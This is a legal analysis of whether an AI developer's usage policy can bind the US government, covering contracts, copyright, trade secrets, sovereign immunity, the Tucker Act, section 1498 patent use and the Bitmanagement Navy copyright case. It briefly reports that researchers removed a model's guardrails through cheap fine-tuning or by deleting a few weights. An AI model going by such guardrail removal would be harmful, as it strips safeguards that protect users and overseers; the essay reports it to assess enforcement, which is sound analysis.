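# Can an AI developer's usage policy bind a government that may take technology and pay compensation?

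## Usage policies, sovereign immunity and the remedies against the United States

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, agree to "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) to drop the company's prohibitions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The dispute raised the more general question of whether a developer's rules on the use of its model can bind a government that may take technology and pay compensation.

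A usage policy is the document in which a developer lists what customers may not do with its models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Disinformation and harassment were the most common, each explicitly banned in 26 policies. Only seven policies named weapons and only seven named surveillance, so Anthropic's two disputed restrictions were fairly unusual. The developer writes the policy alone, and it binds nobody without some legal or technical mechanism to enforce it. Which mechanisms work depends on who the customer is and whose computers run the model.

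### The sources of a usage policy's force

A usage policy ordinarily binds a customer by contract. Developers write the policy into their terms of service or a license, as Klyman describes, and a customer who accepts those terms promises to follow it. A model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but it is not a contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, find that most US courts require little more than reasonable notice of the terms to form a contract.

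Enforcing it is harder. A contract binds only the people who made it, so a third party who obtains the model or its output from a customer has promised the developer nothing. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." They also warn that federal copyright law may preempt (override) a state-law contract claim that amounts to a private copyright in something copyright does not protect. Courts disagree about how far preemption extends. The Seventh Circuit held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) that a simple two-party contract differs in kind from a copyright and is not preempted, while the Second Circuit is much more willing to find such claims preempted. Responsible-use terms are more likely to survive than bans on building competing models, because a rule against impersonating people, for example, targets something other than copying. Preemption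 probably matters less where the customer is a federal agency, since federal law governs the government's own contracts, but it could still matter in a suit against a reseller.

A copyright license can do more than a bare contract, if there is a copyright to license. The license permits what would otherwise infringe, and its terms can be conditions or covenants. A condition limits the permission, so a user who exceeds it can infringe copyright. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it is only breach of contract. The Federal Circuit treated the terms of an open-source license as conditions in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit required a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. It held that players who broke a video game's rules by running bots had breached a covenant but had not infringed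 copyright. A ban on surveillance looks more like the ban on bots, because it governs what the user does with the software and does not restrict copying.

Copyright may not protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights have no human author, because people select the data and methods but an automated process sets the billions of values. They also argue that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are. Copyright does protect a program's machine code even though no human can read it, but they distinguish weights on the ground that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. The software that runs the weights probably does have copyright, but a user can swap in other software. The conclusion about weights is a prediction of how courts will rule, but it is well argued,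 and a developer would be unwise to rest a prohibition on copyright alone.

Trade secrecy has no such authorship problem. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids people to acquire that information by improper means or to use it in breach of a duty of confidence. Weights kept on guarded servers fit this description well, unlike published weights. The law also permits reverse engineering, and it offers little protection against a paying customer who types a forbidden request into the developer's service, because that customer never obtains the secret.

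The developer's remaining remedy is its control over the service. It can slow or close an account, train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its outputs. Only this kind of enforcement has much of a track record. When a political action committee used OpenAI's model to build a talking imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the account of the company that had made it. Henderson and Lemley, writing in late 2024, knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its responsible-use terms. But the developer has to detect misuse before it can act on it, and refusals are fragile. Researchers removed the guardrails from a version of ChatGPT by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's own customization service.

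### Three ways a government can hold a model

With hosted access, the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the agency sends requests and receives answers. Every kind of force is available, although copyright matters little because the agency never copies the weights. The developer has a direct contract, keeps its secret, and can see traffic and cut it off.

Even if a developer is able to cut off a federal customer, it may not have the right to. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, points to a disputes clause that Pentagon procurement rules make mandatory. Under it, the contractor "shall proceed diligently with performance of this contract" while a dispute is pending, and must comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. Trope's example is Project Maven, for which Google built software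 to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel. Management declined and, in Trope's view, probably had no right to cancel anyway. Google left by not seeking the follow-on work. A developer could reply that refusing a use the contract never covered is not a failure to perform. But the contracting officer can reject that reading first, and a developer that cuts off service while it appeals risks being in breach. The clause binds only where the procurement regulations apply, and the Pentagon also buys prototypes through agreements that fall outside them, so a developer's right to cut off service depends on the particular contract.

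When an agency uses a model through a contractor or a classified cloud, an intermediary stands between it and the developer. This already happens, since Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei. If the developer's contract is with the intermediary, the agency has promised the developer nothing unless it signed something too. Klyman notes that developers' contracts with cloud companies and other distributors often contain use restrictions, but how far those contracts alter the published policy is unclear. The developer can sue the intermediary, a private company, but this helps only as far as the intermediary controls what the agency does. Even that suit may be unavailable for patents and copyrights, because the government can authorize a contractor's infringement, which leaves the owner with a claim against the government instead. Secrecy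 weakens technical control most. If the developer's staff cannot read the prompts on a classified network, they will not know when to enforce the policy, and whether they could suspend the service depends on who runs the servers. The developer can still withhold the next version, but that is a weaker form of control.

Once the weights are on the government's own machines, the developer can no longer cut off access, and the government can run or change the model without the developer's help. Henderson and Lemley cite work in which removing just 3% of a model's weights was enough to remove its guardrails. The developer keeps its contract rights if the government signed a contract, and its trade secret rights if the government received the weights in confidence. Copyright protection remains doubtful. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, then gave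 up as the copies multiplied, which suggests that legal rights can do little once the weights are out of the developer's hands. The Pentagon has reasons to prefer holding the weights itself. Trope describes its August 2025 guide on intellectual property in AI programs, which is meant to secure the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the original contractor's help.

The closer the model comes to running on the government's own machines, the more the usage restriction depends on a judge who will order the government to obey it.

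### What a court can order against the United States

Judges often order a private licensee to stop a use that the license forbids. The owner of a patent, a copyright or a trade secret can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a defendant who ignores the order is in contempt of court. But since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner seeking an injunction has had to show, among other things, an irreparable injury that money would not cure. Courts have applied much the same test to copyright, and a party to a contract must meet a similar requirement. Still, the possibility that a court will shut down the licensee's project strengthens the owner's position in negotiations.

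The United States has sovereign immunity, so it can be sued only where a statute gives its consent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in 2025 that suits against the federal government are "available by grace and not by right", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026). Congress also decides what relief is available in these suits. A plaintiff may therefore have a valid right against the government but no court with the power to enforce it.

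In the early republic, a person with a claim against the government mostly had to petition Congress for payment. Congress set up a claims court in 1855 but did not let it issue final judgments (Federal Bar Association, 2007). Abraham Lincoln told Congress in 1861 that it was "as much the duty of Government to render prompt judgment against itself" as to judge between private citizens, and Congress gave the court that power in 1866. The Tucker Act of 1887 is still the main statute for money claims against the government, and the Court of Federal Claims now hears most of the large ones.

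The Act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *Claims against United States generally; actions involving Tennessee Valley Authority*, covers claims founded on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or an express or implied contract with the United States. It also covers other claims for damages "not sounding in tort" (a tort is a civil wrong such as negligence). According to the LSU Law Center's *The Tucker Act*, the court mainly hears contract disputes, tax refund claims and claims over takings, in which the government acquires private property and owes just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Claims over $10,000 generally have to be brought there.

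The Tucker Act gives the Court of Federal Claims jurisdiction, but a plaintiff still needs some other law that entitles it to money. Jacobson and Lewis (2025) explain in *Overcoming the Tucker Act After Department of Education v. California* that courts presume damages are due for breach of contract. A constitutional provision has to be "money-mandating", meaning that a court can fairly read it as requiring compensation. The Takings Clause meets this test, but the First Amendment, due process and equal protection do not. A developer could therefore claim damages in the Court of Federal Claims if an agency broke a contractual limit on use, and compensation if the agency took its weights. That court could not provide a remedy if the agency punished the developer for its public statements.

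The same court has almost no power to order the government to stop. The statute lets it restore an employee to a position or correct records when that completes a money judgment. It can also decide certain nonmonetary disputes with contractors once a contracting officer has ruled, including disputes over "rights in tangible or intangible property", so a developer might obtain a ruling on what its license allows. The court can issue an injunction in a bid protest, in which a company challenges how an agency ran or awarded a procurement, but it must give due regard to national defense and national security. A bid protest can delay the purchase of a model, but it was not designed to control how soldiers use the model afterward. Outside bid protests, according to Marzulla Law, contract plaintiffs may seek damages but generally cannot obtain an injunction or specific performance, an order to carry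 out the contract as written.

Federal district courts can order the government to stop an action under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute people use to challenge the decisions of federal agencies. The APA waives sovereign immunity for suits seeking "relief other than money damages", but not where another statute "expressly or impliedly forbids" the relief. The government regularly argues that the Tucker Act, by offering money for broken contracts, impliedly forbids any other remedy. If that is right, a developer could not get an order holding the Pentagon to a contract clause on surveillance, because the district court could not hear the claim and the Court of Federal Claims, which could hear it, cannot grant the order.

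How often the argument succeeds depends on what counts as a contract claim. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told judges to consider the source of the plaintiff's right and the kind of relief it seeks. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988) that a district court may grant specific relief under the APA even when the result is that the government pays money. Since 2025, suits over canceled federal grants have made it less clear which claims count as contract claims. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), five justices suspended an order that had blocked the cancellation of teacher-training grants, reasoning that the APA's waiver does not reach orders "to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money". In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025), four justices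 would have sent the whole dispute to the claims court and four would have left it all in district court. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote, concluding that claims to restore particular grants belonged in the claims court but that the challenge to the agency's general guidance could stay in district court. Plaintiffs may have to bring the two one after the other, because a separate statute bars the claims court from hearing a claim while another court has a case on substantially the same facts.

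None of this is settled. These were emergency rulings, made without full briefing, and the Court had still not given a full decision when The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026) appeared in July. Woolhandler (2026) argues that the district judge in the health grants case was right to review the terminations under the APA. Lower courts are still working out how to apply the rulings. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports that a federal court in Illinois kept a case in which several states challenged a White House budget office directive ending more than $600 million in public health grants, because the states attacked the policy and did not ask for payment. In a case about climate grants, the D.C. Circuit told the trial judge to leave the question "for another day" if the case turned out to be moot. Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims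 Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight* covers another Illinois ruling, which sent a dispute over two education grants to the claims court but found that the First Amendment claims could probably stay.

A developer might argue that the California order does not cover a promise not to use a model for surveillance, because such a promise is not an "obligation to pay money". I doubt this would succeed, since the older objection to ordering the government to perform its contracts never depended on whether the government had promised to pay money. The grant cases help a developer more when it complains about something other than the contract, such as a general policy or a reprisal. Trope recounts that Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in late March 2026 against the Pentagon's measures to punish it, but that suit concerned the treatment of the company, not a forbidden use of Claude.

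A challenger can avoid the need for a waiver by showing that an official acted outside the powers that the law confers, because courts treat such an act as the official's own and sovereign immunity does not apply. Jacobson and Lewis, who wrote to help challengers, recommend this route for constitutional claims. They report that a government lawyer conceded in March 2025 that the Tucker Act defense does not apply to a claim of this type based on the separation of powers. The route is poorly suited to enforcing a usage policy. The Pentagon asked for *lawful* uses, and an official who puts a model to a lawful use that a contract forbids breaches the contract without exceeding any power. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), where a buyer of surplus government coal tried to stop an official from selling it to someone else. The Court said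 that a breach of contract, if there was one, did not take the official outside his authority.

### Property rules and liability rules

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers the standard terms for this difference in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, nobody may take an entitlement without the holder's consent, so the holder sets the price and may refuse to sell at all. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take the entitlement without consent and pay afterward, in an amount set by a court or other public body. A homeowner is protected by a property rule against the neighbors, but only by a liability rule against a state that wants the land for a road.

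Suppose an agency would gain $30 million from a use that the developer forbids. Permission for comparable uses sells for about $10 million, but the developer would not agree for less than $50 million, because it expects to lose staff and customers and thinks the use is dangerous. Under a property rule, there is no deal and the use does not happen. Under a liability rule, the agency goes ahead and a court awards the developer the market price of $10 million. The agency is then $20 million better off, and the developer, by its own estimate, is $40 million worse off. The award would still be $10 million if the developer would have refused at any price.

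Calabresi and Melamed considered liability rules useful in their own right where bargaining breaks down, as when a town needs a thousand adjoining plots for a park and each owner can hold out for a very high price. The Pentagon could argue that the sole supplier of a vital military capability is in the same position as the last owner to sell. That argument is weaker where several developers sell comparable models, since an agency refused by one can buy from another. Market price is also an especially poor measure of a seller's loss when its reasons for refusing are not commercial. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, it is a fair indication that fees do not capture what some refusals are worth to the company.

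A usage policy is written as if a property rule applied. It lists forbidden uses without setting prices for them, so a customer who wants one must ask the developer for permission. A developer that provides hosted access can get something close to that protection by closing the account, if the disputes clause allows it. If it has to go to court against the United States, it will usually be protected only by a liability rule, under which the government can go ahead with the use and pay compensation.

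## Patents: the government may use an invention and pay

Patents are the clearest example of a liability rule that Congress wrote for the government's benefit. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention, typically for about 20 years. But the owner can seek only money from the United States, and before 1910 many owners could not recover any.

### The gap before 1910

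John Schillinger held a patent on concrete pavement laid in separate blocks, with tar paper between them. In 1875 the Architect of the Capitol invited bids to pave the Capitol grounds. The holders of the local rights to the patent bid 45 cents a square foot. A contractor named Cook won the job at 28.5 cents. The rights holders said he used Schillinger's method without permission. They protested, and in 1887 they sued the United States in the Court of Claims, a forerunner of the Court of Federal Claims. They sought about $250,000, their estimate of what the government had saved. That was more than three times the cost of the pavement at Cook's price.

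In *Schillinger v. United States* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the claims court had no power to hear the case because the Tucker Act excluded claims "sounding in tort" and the unlicensed use of a patent was a tort. A patent owner could recover from the government only on a contract, which a court could infer from the parties' conduct only if they had in some sense agreed. An earlier inventor had invited the government to adopt his infantry equipment, so the government owed him for using it. Schillinger's successors had objected from the start, so there was no agreement to infer. A patent owner who refused permission could therefore recover nothing from the government if it used the invention anyway.

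An owner could still sue the responsible officer personally. But in 1896 and 1904 the Supreme Court refused to let owners use such suits to interfere with property in the government's possession, and an officer had far less money than the Treasury to pay damages. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in *Schillinger* because he thought a claim for the use of a patent rested on the Constitution's promise of compensation and so fell within the Tucker Act.

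On June 25, 1910, Congress passed an Act that let a patent owner recover "reasonable compensation" in the Court of Claims whenever the United States used the invention without a license. The owner no longer had to show any agreement with the government.

### Krupp's field guns

The Act soon came before the Supreme Court in a suit about artillery. Fried. Krupp, the German arms maker, owned three US patents on guns and gun carriages, and believed that the US Army's "Model of 1902" field guns copied its inventions. In June 1907 Krupp sued William Crozier, the Army's Chief of Ordnance, who was in charge of making the guns.

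Krupp narrowed its suit to get around sovereign immunity. It gave up its claims to damages and profits, left alone the guns the Army already had, and asked only for a permanent injunction against making more. The government replied that a court with that power could close every arsenal in the country. The appeals court in Washington sided with Krupp in 1908 because it saw a difference between disturbing the government's property and stopping an officer from taking someone else's property.

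Congress passed the 1910 Act before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Crozier v. Fried. Krupp Aktiengesellschaft* (1912), and the Court based its decision on the Act. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that Congress, by giving the owner a claim for payment, had adopted the officer's infringement as the government's own act. The infringement then became a "rightful appropriation" under eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The government had taken a license to use the inventions, and Krupp kept the patents. White added that the government may take property before paying for it if it provides a reasonably fair and prompt way to set the amount and pay it. He thought the Act did so.

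There was no basis for an injunction once the government's use was lawful. White wrote that even if Krupp had already won an injunction, it could have lasted only until the government appropriated the right to use the patents. He also gave weight to the fact that the patents covered weapons, because interfering with their manufacture might do "grave detriment to the very existence of government". The Court ordered the suit dismissed and left Krupp free to seek compensation.

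Krupp had objected about as clearly as an owner can, but no court ordered the Army to stop. Krupp could only claim a fee, and to collect it, the company would have had to prove that the guns infringed its patents and overcome any defense a private infringer could raise.

### Extending the rule to contractors

It was unclear whether the 1910 Act protected the private shipyards that built the Navy's destroyers. One of them, Cramp, had installed patented turbine engines in destroyers without the patent owners' consent. When the owners sued, Cramp argued that the Act had given the government a license under every patent, and that contractors building for the government shared that license.

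The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Cramp & Sons Co. v. Curtis Turbine Co.* (1918). White, who also wrote this opinion, pointed out that the Act provided compensation for use "without license", which would make little sense if the government already held a license to every patent. He also held that a company does not acquire the government's power to take property merely by signing a contract with it. Cramp had promised in its contract to protect the Navy against patent claims, so the shipyard itself was liable for the infringement.

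The decision came in March 1918, with the country at war. On April 20 the acting Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Senate's naval committee to ask for an amendment. In his letter, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928), he warned that manufacturers now faced injunctions and punitive damages and were "reluctant to take contracts". On July 1, less than four months after the Court had confirmed that patent owners could stop a military supplier, Congress amended the Act to remove that power. The 1910 version had said that an owner "may recover" compensation. The new one said that the owner's remedy "shall be" a suit against the United States, and it covered manufacture "for" the government as well as by it.

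In *Richmond Screw Anchor*, contractors had made 810 patented cargo beams for the government without a license. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the amendment was meant to relieve the contractor "entirely from liability of every kind". He saw a constitutional difficulty in this, because Congress had taken away a claim that one private party held against another. The company suing had bought its claims along with the patent, and an older statute made most transferred claims against the government void. If that statute applied, the company would have lost its claim against the contractors and received nothing in return. The Court therefore refused to apply it, presuming that Congress meant to give owners the "exact equivalent" of what it took from them.

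### Section 1498(a), phrase by phrase

These rules now form section 1498(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Patent and copyright cases* with a similar rule for copyright in section 1498(b). Section 1498(a) applies when someone uses or manufactures a patented invention "by or for the United States" without a license or other lawful right. An agency does not have to ask the owner first or announce that it is using a special power. If it holds a license for some uses and goes beyond them, the extra use is unlicensed, so the government owes more money and the owner can sue for it.

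The words "for the United States" extend the statute to private companies. A later paragraph covers "a contractor, a subcontractor, or any person, firm, or corporation" acting "for the Government" and with its "authorization or consent". KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* reports that Congress added this paragraph to remove any doubt about the 1918 amendment. The government's consent moves the patent owner's claim from the contractor to the United States. It usually comes from a standard clause in the procurement contract, which does not have to name any patent. Another clause may require the contractor to reimburse the government, as Cramp's did, but it binds only those two parties and gives the owner no way to stop the work.

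In February 2026 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals and appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, agreed that section 1498 made the NASA contractor AeroVironment immune from a patent claim. The company built the Ingenuity helicopter that NASA sent to Mars and a copy, called Terry, for use on Earth. Paul and David Arlton said that both infringed their patent on a rotary-wing vehicle. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026) describes the ruling.

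### Vaccine doses and the meaning of "for the Government"

Courts have not settled how far "for the Government" reaches when a contractor's product goes to private citizens. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine uses lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that carry genetic instructions into cells. Arbutus and Genevant, which own patents on that technology, sued Moderna in Delaware. Moderna replied that it had made many of the doses under a federal contract, and that the patent owners could therefore sue only the United States over those doses.

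The trial judge rejected most of this defense on February 2, 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, written in support of the patent owners, describes the ruling as holding that section 1498(a) does not protect a company when the government pays it for doses that private companies distribute to private citizens. The judge treated doses that went to federal employees differently. The parties settled a month later but left the legal question open for appeal. According to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026), Moderna agreed to pay $950 million, and up to $1.3 billion more if the Federal Circuit upholds the ruling.

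The government wants the ruling reversed. It supported Moderna in the trial court, according to ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports the company again on appeal. The American Intellectual Property Law Association argues in a brief, summarized in AIPLA (2026), that acting "for the Government" and having its consent are separate requirements, and that courts must decide whether a contractor meets them. If the government's word were enough, an agency could protect a favored supplier from an injunction by telling the court that the supplier was working for it. In late July 2026, the Fed Circuit Blog's *Arbutus Biopharma Corp. v. Moderna, Inc* page still listed the opinion as forthcoming. A ruling before 2027 would be fairly quick for an appeal that began in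 March.

A win for the patent owners would help an AI developer only in marginal cases. For example, it might let the developer sue a contractor that used its patented method in a federally funded service for private hospitals. But a contractor that analyzes intercepted messages or builds weapons for the Pentagon is working for the government under any interpretation.

### What the owner receives

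The statute entitles the patent owner to "reasonable and entire compensation". *Leesona Corp. v. United States*, a U.S. Court of Claims decision, shows how a court calculates that amount and treats an owner that did not want to sell.

Leesona had developed a battery that a soldier could recharge by replacing its zinc plates. It planned to enter the battery business and would not license anyone else to make the batteries in the United States. In 1969 Leesona signed a contract that the Marine Corps had sent it, but the Marine Corps then refused to ratify the contract. The Marine Corps asked for competing bids, using specifications that Leesona had helped to prepare, and gave the work to a cheaper bidder, Eagle Picher. Trial Judge Browne called the government's conduct "despicable" and awarded more than $3.5 million. He doubled the royalty to punish the government and added Leesona's lost profits,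 the government's savings, some attorneys' fees and an allowance for the delay in payment.

In 1979 the full court threw out most of this. It said that using the patents was not in itself bad faith, because the government "had the legal right to take" them. Compensation depended on "what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained", which ruled out punitive damages and attorneys' fees. A court could use lost profits and government savings to estimate the value of a license, but Leesona could not collect them on top of a royalty or recover for the harm to its wider business. Leesona had also argued that Congress added the word "entire" in 1918 to make up for the loss of the injunction. The court read the word as showing that the remedy was exclusive, although it admitted that losing the injunction was "very much a change for the worse" for owners.

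The court then imagined a negotiation between a willing buyer and a willing seller, though it acknowledged that treating Leesona as willing was "an assumption contrary to fact". The company's refusal still affected the price. Leesona's foreign licenses carried royalties of up to 5 percent, but the court reasoned that the company would have charged far more to give up its exclusive position at home. The court set the royalty at 10 percent of a $2,667,122.81 base, or about $267,000 before interest, compared with the $12,349 the government had proposed.

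An owner's reluctance to license can therefore raise the royalty, at least where the reluctance has a commercial reason. A developer could argue that it would lose customers and staff by permitting a use its policy forbids, and that a willing seller in its position would have charged for that loss. Its belief that the use was wrong would be much harder to price, because the court's method assumes that the parties would have reached a deal.

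The amounts can still be large. In *Hughes Aircraft Company v. United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit upheld a 1 percent royalty on 81 spacecraft that had cost $3.577 billion, or nearly $36 million before interest, for a patent on controlling a satellite's orientation. The trial court had found that a larger royalty base leads to a lower rate, and it had also counted against Hughes that the government's license was not exclusive and came without know-how. Hughes had sued in 1973, 23 years before the Federal Circuit's decision.

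Interest makes up for some of the delay. The Supreme Court held in *Waite v. United States* (1931) that compensation is not "entire" without interest. Since 1996 the statute has also let independent inventors, nonprofits and companies with no more than 500 employees recover reasonable legal costs, unless the government's position was substantially justified or special circumstances would make an award unjust. Those exceptions do not apply once a case has been pending for more than ten years. A large AI company would normally have to pay its own lawyers. Section 1498 also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which could matter if an agency used a patented method at an overseas base.

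### Whether the Constitution also requires payment

If Congress repealed or narrowed section 1498, an owner's right to payment would depend on whether a patent is "private property" under the Takings Clause. Courts have disagreed on this. The opinion in *Cramp* described patent rights as property that the Constitution protects. In *Hughes*, the Federal Circuit called the government's unlicensed use of a patent a taking under the Fifth Amendment.

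The same court took the opposite view in *Zoltek v. United States* (2006). Zoltek claimed that contractors for the F-22 fighter had used its patented process for making carbon-fiber sheets. Because some of the work was done in Japan, the court held that the exclusion for foreign claims barred the suit under section 1498. It then held that Zoltek could not rely on the Takings Clause either. It read *Schillinger* as still controlling, and reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed to pass the 1910 Act if the Constitution already gave patent owners a claim. In 2012 the court abandoned its reading of the statute and let Zoltek proceed under section 1498, so it no longer had to decide the constitutional question and left it open.

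Those who deny that patents are property in this sense describe them as public franchises, which Congress grants for a limited time and a public purpose. Congress did not have to grant patents at all, so on this view it could grant something less, such as a right to exclude everyone except the government. The Supreme Court addressed a version of this argument in *James v. Campbell* (1882) by comparing a patent to a grant of public land, which the government cannot take back from the buyer without paying. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that the government may freely use whatever it grants, but it was not necessary to the decision. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Court treated patents as public franchises when it let the Patent Office reconsider them, but it warned against reading the decision to mean that patents are not property under the Takings Clause.

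Winning on this point would stop Congress from taking away a patent owner's right to compensation, and might fill gaps in the statute. It would not restore the owner's ability to get an injunction, because the Takings Clause guarantees only payment.

### Cipro and the power as a threat

The government can also benefit from the power without using it. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to news organizations and the Senate, the government wanted to stockpile Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to buy from generic manufacturers if Bayer did not lower its price. Bayer soon agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from the $1.77 the government had been paying.

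The threat probably helped, but the government was also placing a very large order, and Bayer risked looking greedy in a national emergency. Bayer was happy to sell the drug and was bargaining over price. It had no objection to how the government would use the drug, so the episode provides little evidence of how a supplier would respond if it did object.

Agencies have often been unwilling to override patents. *Public Patent Powers*, a survey of the U.S. Code, counts 113 provisions in 68 laws that give the executive branch some control over patents. It also finds that the National Institutes of Health has repeatedly refused requests to license competitors to make drugs developed with federal money. One of these drugs, the cancer treatment Xtandi, cost Medicare more than $7.8 billion over five years. The requests relied on a different statute, but the refusals suggest that an agency may leave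 a patent alone even when the government is paying a great deal for the product.

The threat to Bayer was credible because other companies knew how to make the drug. If Bayer had refused, the government could have bought the same tablets from someone else.

### What the Pentagon could do with an AI patent

Suppose a developer patents an efficient way to run a large model and licenses it for every purpose except mass surveillance. The Pentagon then has a contractor use the method for mass surveillance, and gives its authorization and consent. The developer cannot get an injunction against either of them under patent law, so the patent restriction would not prevent the surveillance. The developer can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge would estimate a royalty. If the part of the program that depended on the invention cost $200 million, the royalty would be $2 million at the rate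 in *Hughes* and $20 million at the rate in *Leesona*, before interest. The restriction would be worth some fraction of that money.

This assumes that the Pentagon or its contractor already has a model to run. Section 1498(a) lets the government practice a patented method, but it does not entitle the government to model weights, training data or source code. Nor does it require the developer to keep its servers running or lend its engineers. The Army did not need Krupp's help because it had its own arsenals and was already making the guns. An agency with a license to a training method would still have to assemble the data, computers and staff to train a comparable model. A patent describes an invention but does not include everything its owner has learned about making it work well. Eagle Picher failed to deliver a reliable version of even Leesona's fairly simple batteries, which the court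 mentioned as one possible reason the military never bought them in the expected quantities.

So section 1498 gives the government little help against a developer that offers only hosted access and closes the account. It matters more once the government or its contractor has the weights, because the developer can't then use a patent to stop them from running the model. But the statute covers only an invention "described in and covered by a patent". Weights that a developer has kept secret are not such an invention, so the government would need another legal basis to take them.

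## Copyright: the Navy's unlicensed copies in Bitmanagement v. United States

Copyright does not require an owner to publish its work, so it could in principle cover secret model weights that no patent describes. The owner can also attach terms to its permission to copy. The closest decided case to a breached usage policy is Bitmanagement v. United States, in which the US Navy broke such a term while installing a graphics program on more than 429,000 computers. The program's owner proved infringement and sought $85.9 million on appeal, but received $154,400.

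### The Navy's floating license

Bitmanagement, a small German company, sells BS Contact Geo, a program that displays three-dimensional scenes. The Navy wanted it for SPIDERS 3D, a virtual-reality tool that lets engineers look around naval bases. Bitmanagement usually sold "seat licenses", each covering one installation on one computer. The Navy bought 119 of them between 2006 and 2012 through an American reseller, Planet 9, and never signed a contract with Bitmanagement.

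Seat licenses worked badly for the Navy because users on its secure network could not contact Bitmanagement for a key to each machine. In 2011 the Navy and Bitmanagement agreed by email to a floating license. The Navy could install the program widely, and a tracking program called Flexera would count the people using it and block anyone else once every license was in use. The Navy had 38 licenses, 20 left over from an earlier purchase and 18 new ones. It expected to use Flexera's records to decide how many more to buy.

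In July 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its unclassified US network, and eventually made 429,604 copies there. Each copy had two parts, a desktop application and a browser plugin. Flexera never tracked the plugin, and in 2015 the Navy switched off tracking of the desktop application too. The Navy ordered 88 more licenses that September, but the order fell through. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. Two months later the Navy removed the program from all its computers and then reinstalled it on 34.

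### From implied permission to infringement

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2019), Judge Edward Damich of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for the Navy after a six-day trial. Bitmanagement had shown that it owned the copyright and that the Navy had copied the program, but Damich found that the company had permitted the copying through its conduct. It had supplied an installer designed for bulk use. When a Navy manager described his plan to track the licenses across much of the network, the company's financial officer replied, "That is our understanding as well." The company answered a later progress report with "thanks for the good news!" and advertised the rollout to other customers. A floating license also made little sense unless the Navy could install more copies than it had licenses.

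Damich treated permission to copy as separate from permission to use. The Copyright Act gives owners a fixed list of exclusive rights, including copying and distribution, and an unlicensed use that conflicts with none of them does not infringe. The two sides never completed the purchase of more licenses, but the Navy had permission to copy when it made its copies, so the government owed nothing.

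The appeals court, the Federal Circuit, disagreed in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021). Despite "grave doubts", it accepted that there was an implied license, which is one that a court infers from the parties' behavior. The government's lawyer had said that both sides were mistaken about whether Flexera would work with the program, and the judges wondered how people who misunderstood the technology could have agreed on anything. But they held that Damich should also have asked whether the Navy had kept to the license's terms.

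The government argued that the Flexera term was only a covenant, which would have left Bitmanagement with a contract claim that it had never brought. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly meant it as a condition, and nobody had written down that this one was a condition. The judges still found that it was, because they saw only one plausible reason for a company to allow mass copying of its product free of charge, which was that Flexera would limit the number of users and show the Navy how many licenses to buy. They contrasted this with a promise to pay, which a customer can keep after receiving the goods, whereas tracking was useful only if it began when the copying did. Flexera had never tracked the plugin, so the Navy had not met the condition and its copies infringed.

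The government also blamed Bitmanagement for supplying software that Flexera could not fully monitor. The court answered that only the Navy could check this, and that if nobody could have met the condition, the Navy could not lawfully have made any copies. By the same reasoning, an agency that had agreed to run a developer's safety software as a condition of copying its model could not excuse itself by pointing out that the software failed on a classified network.

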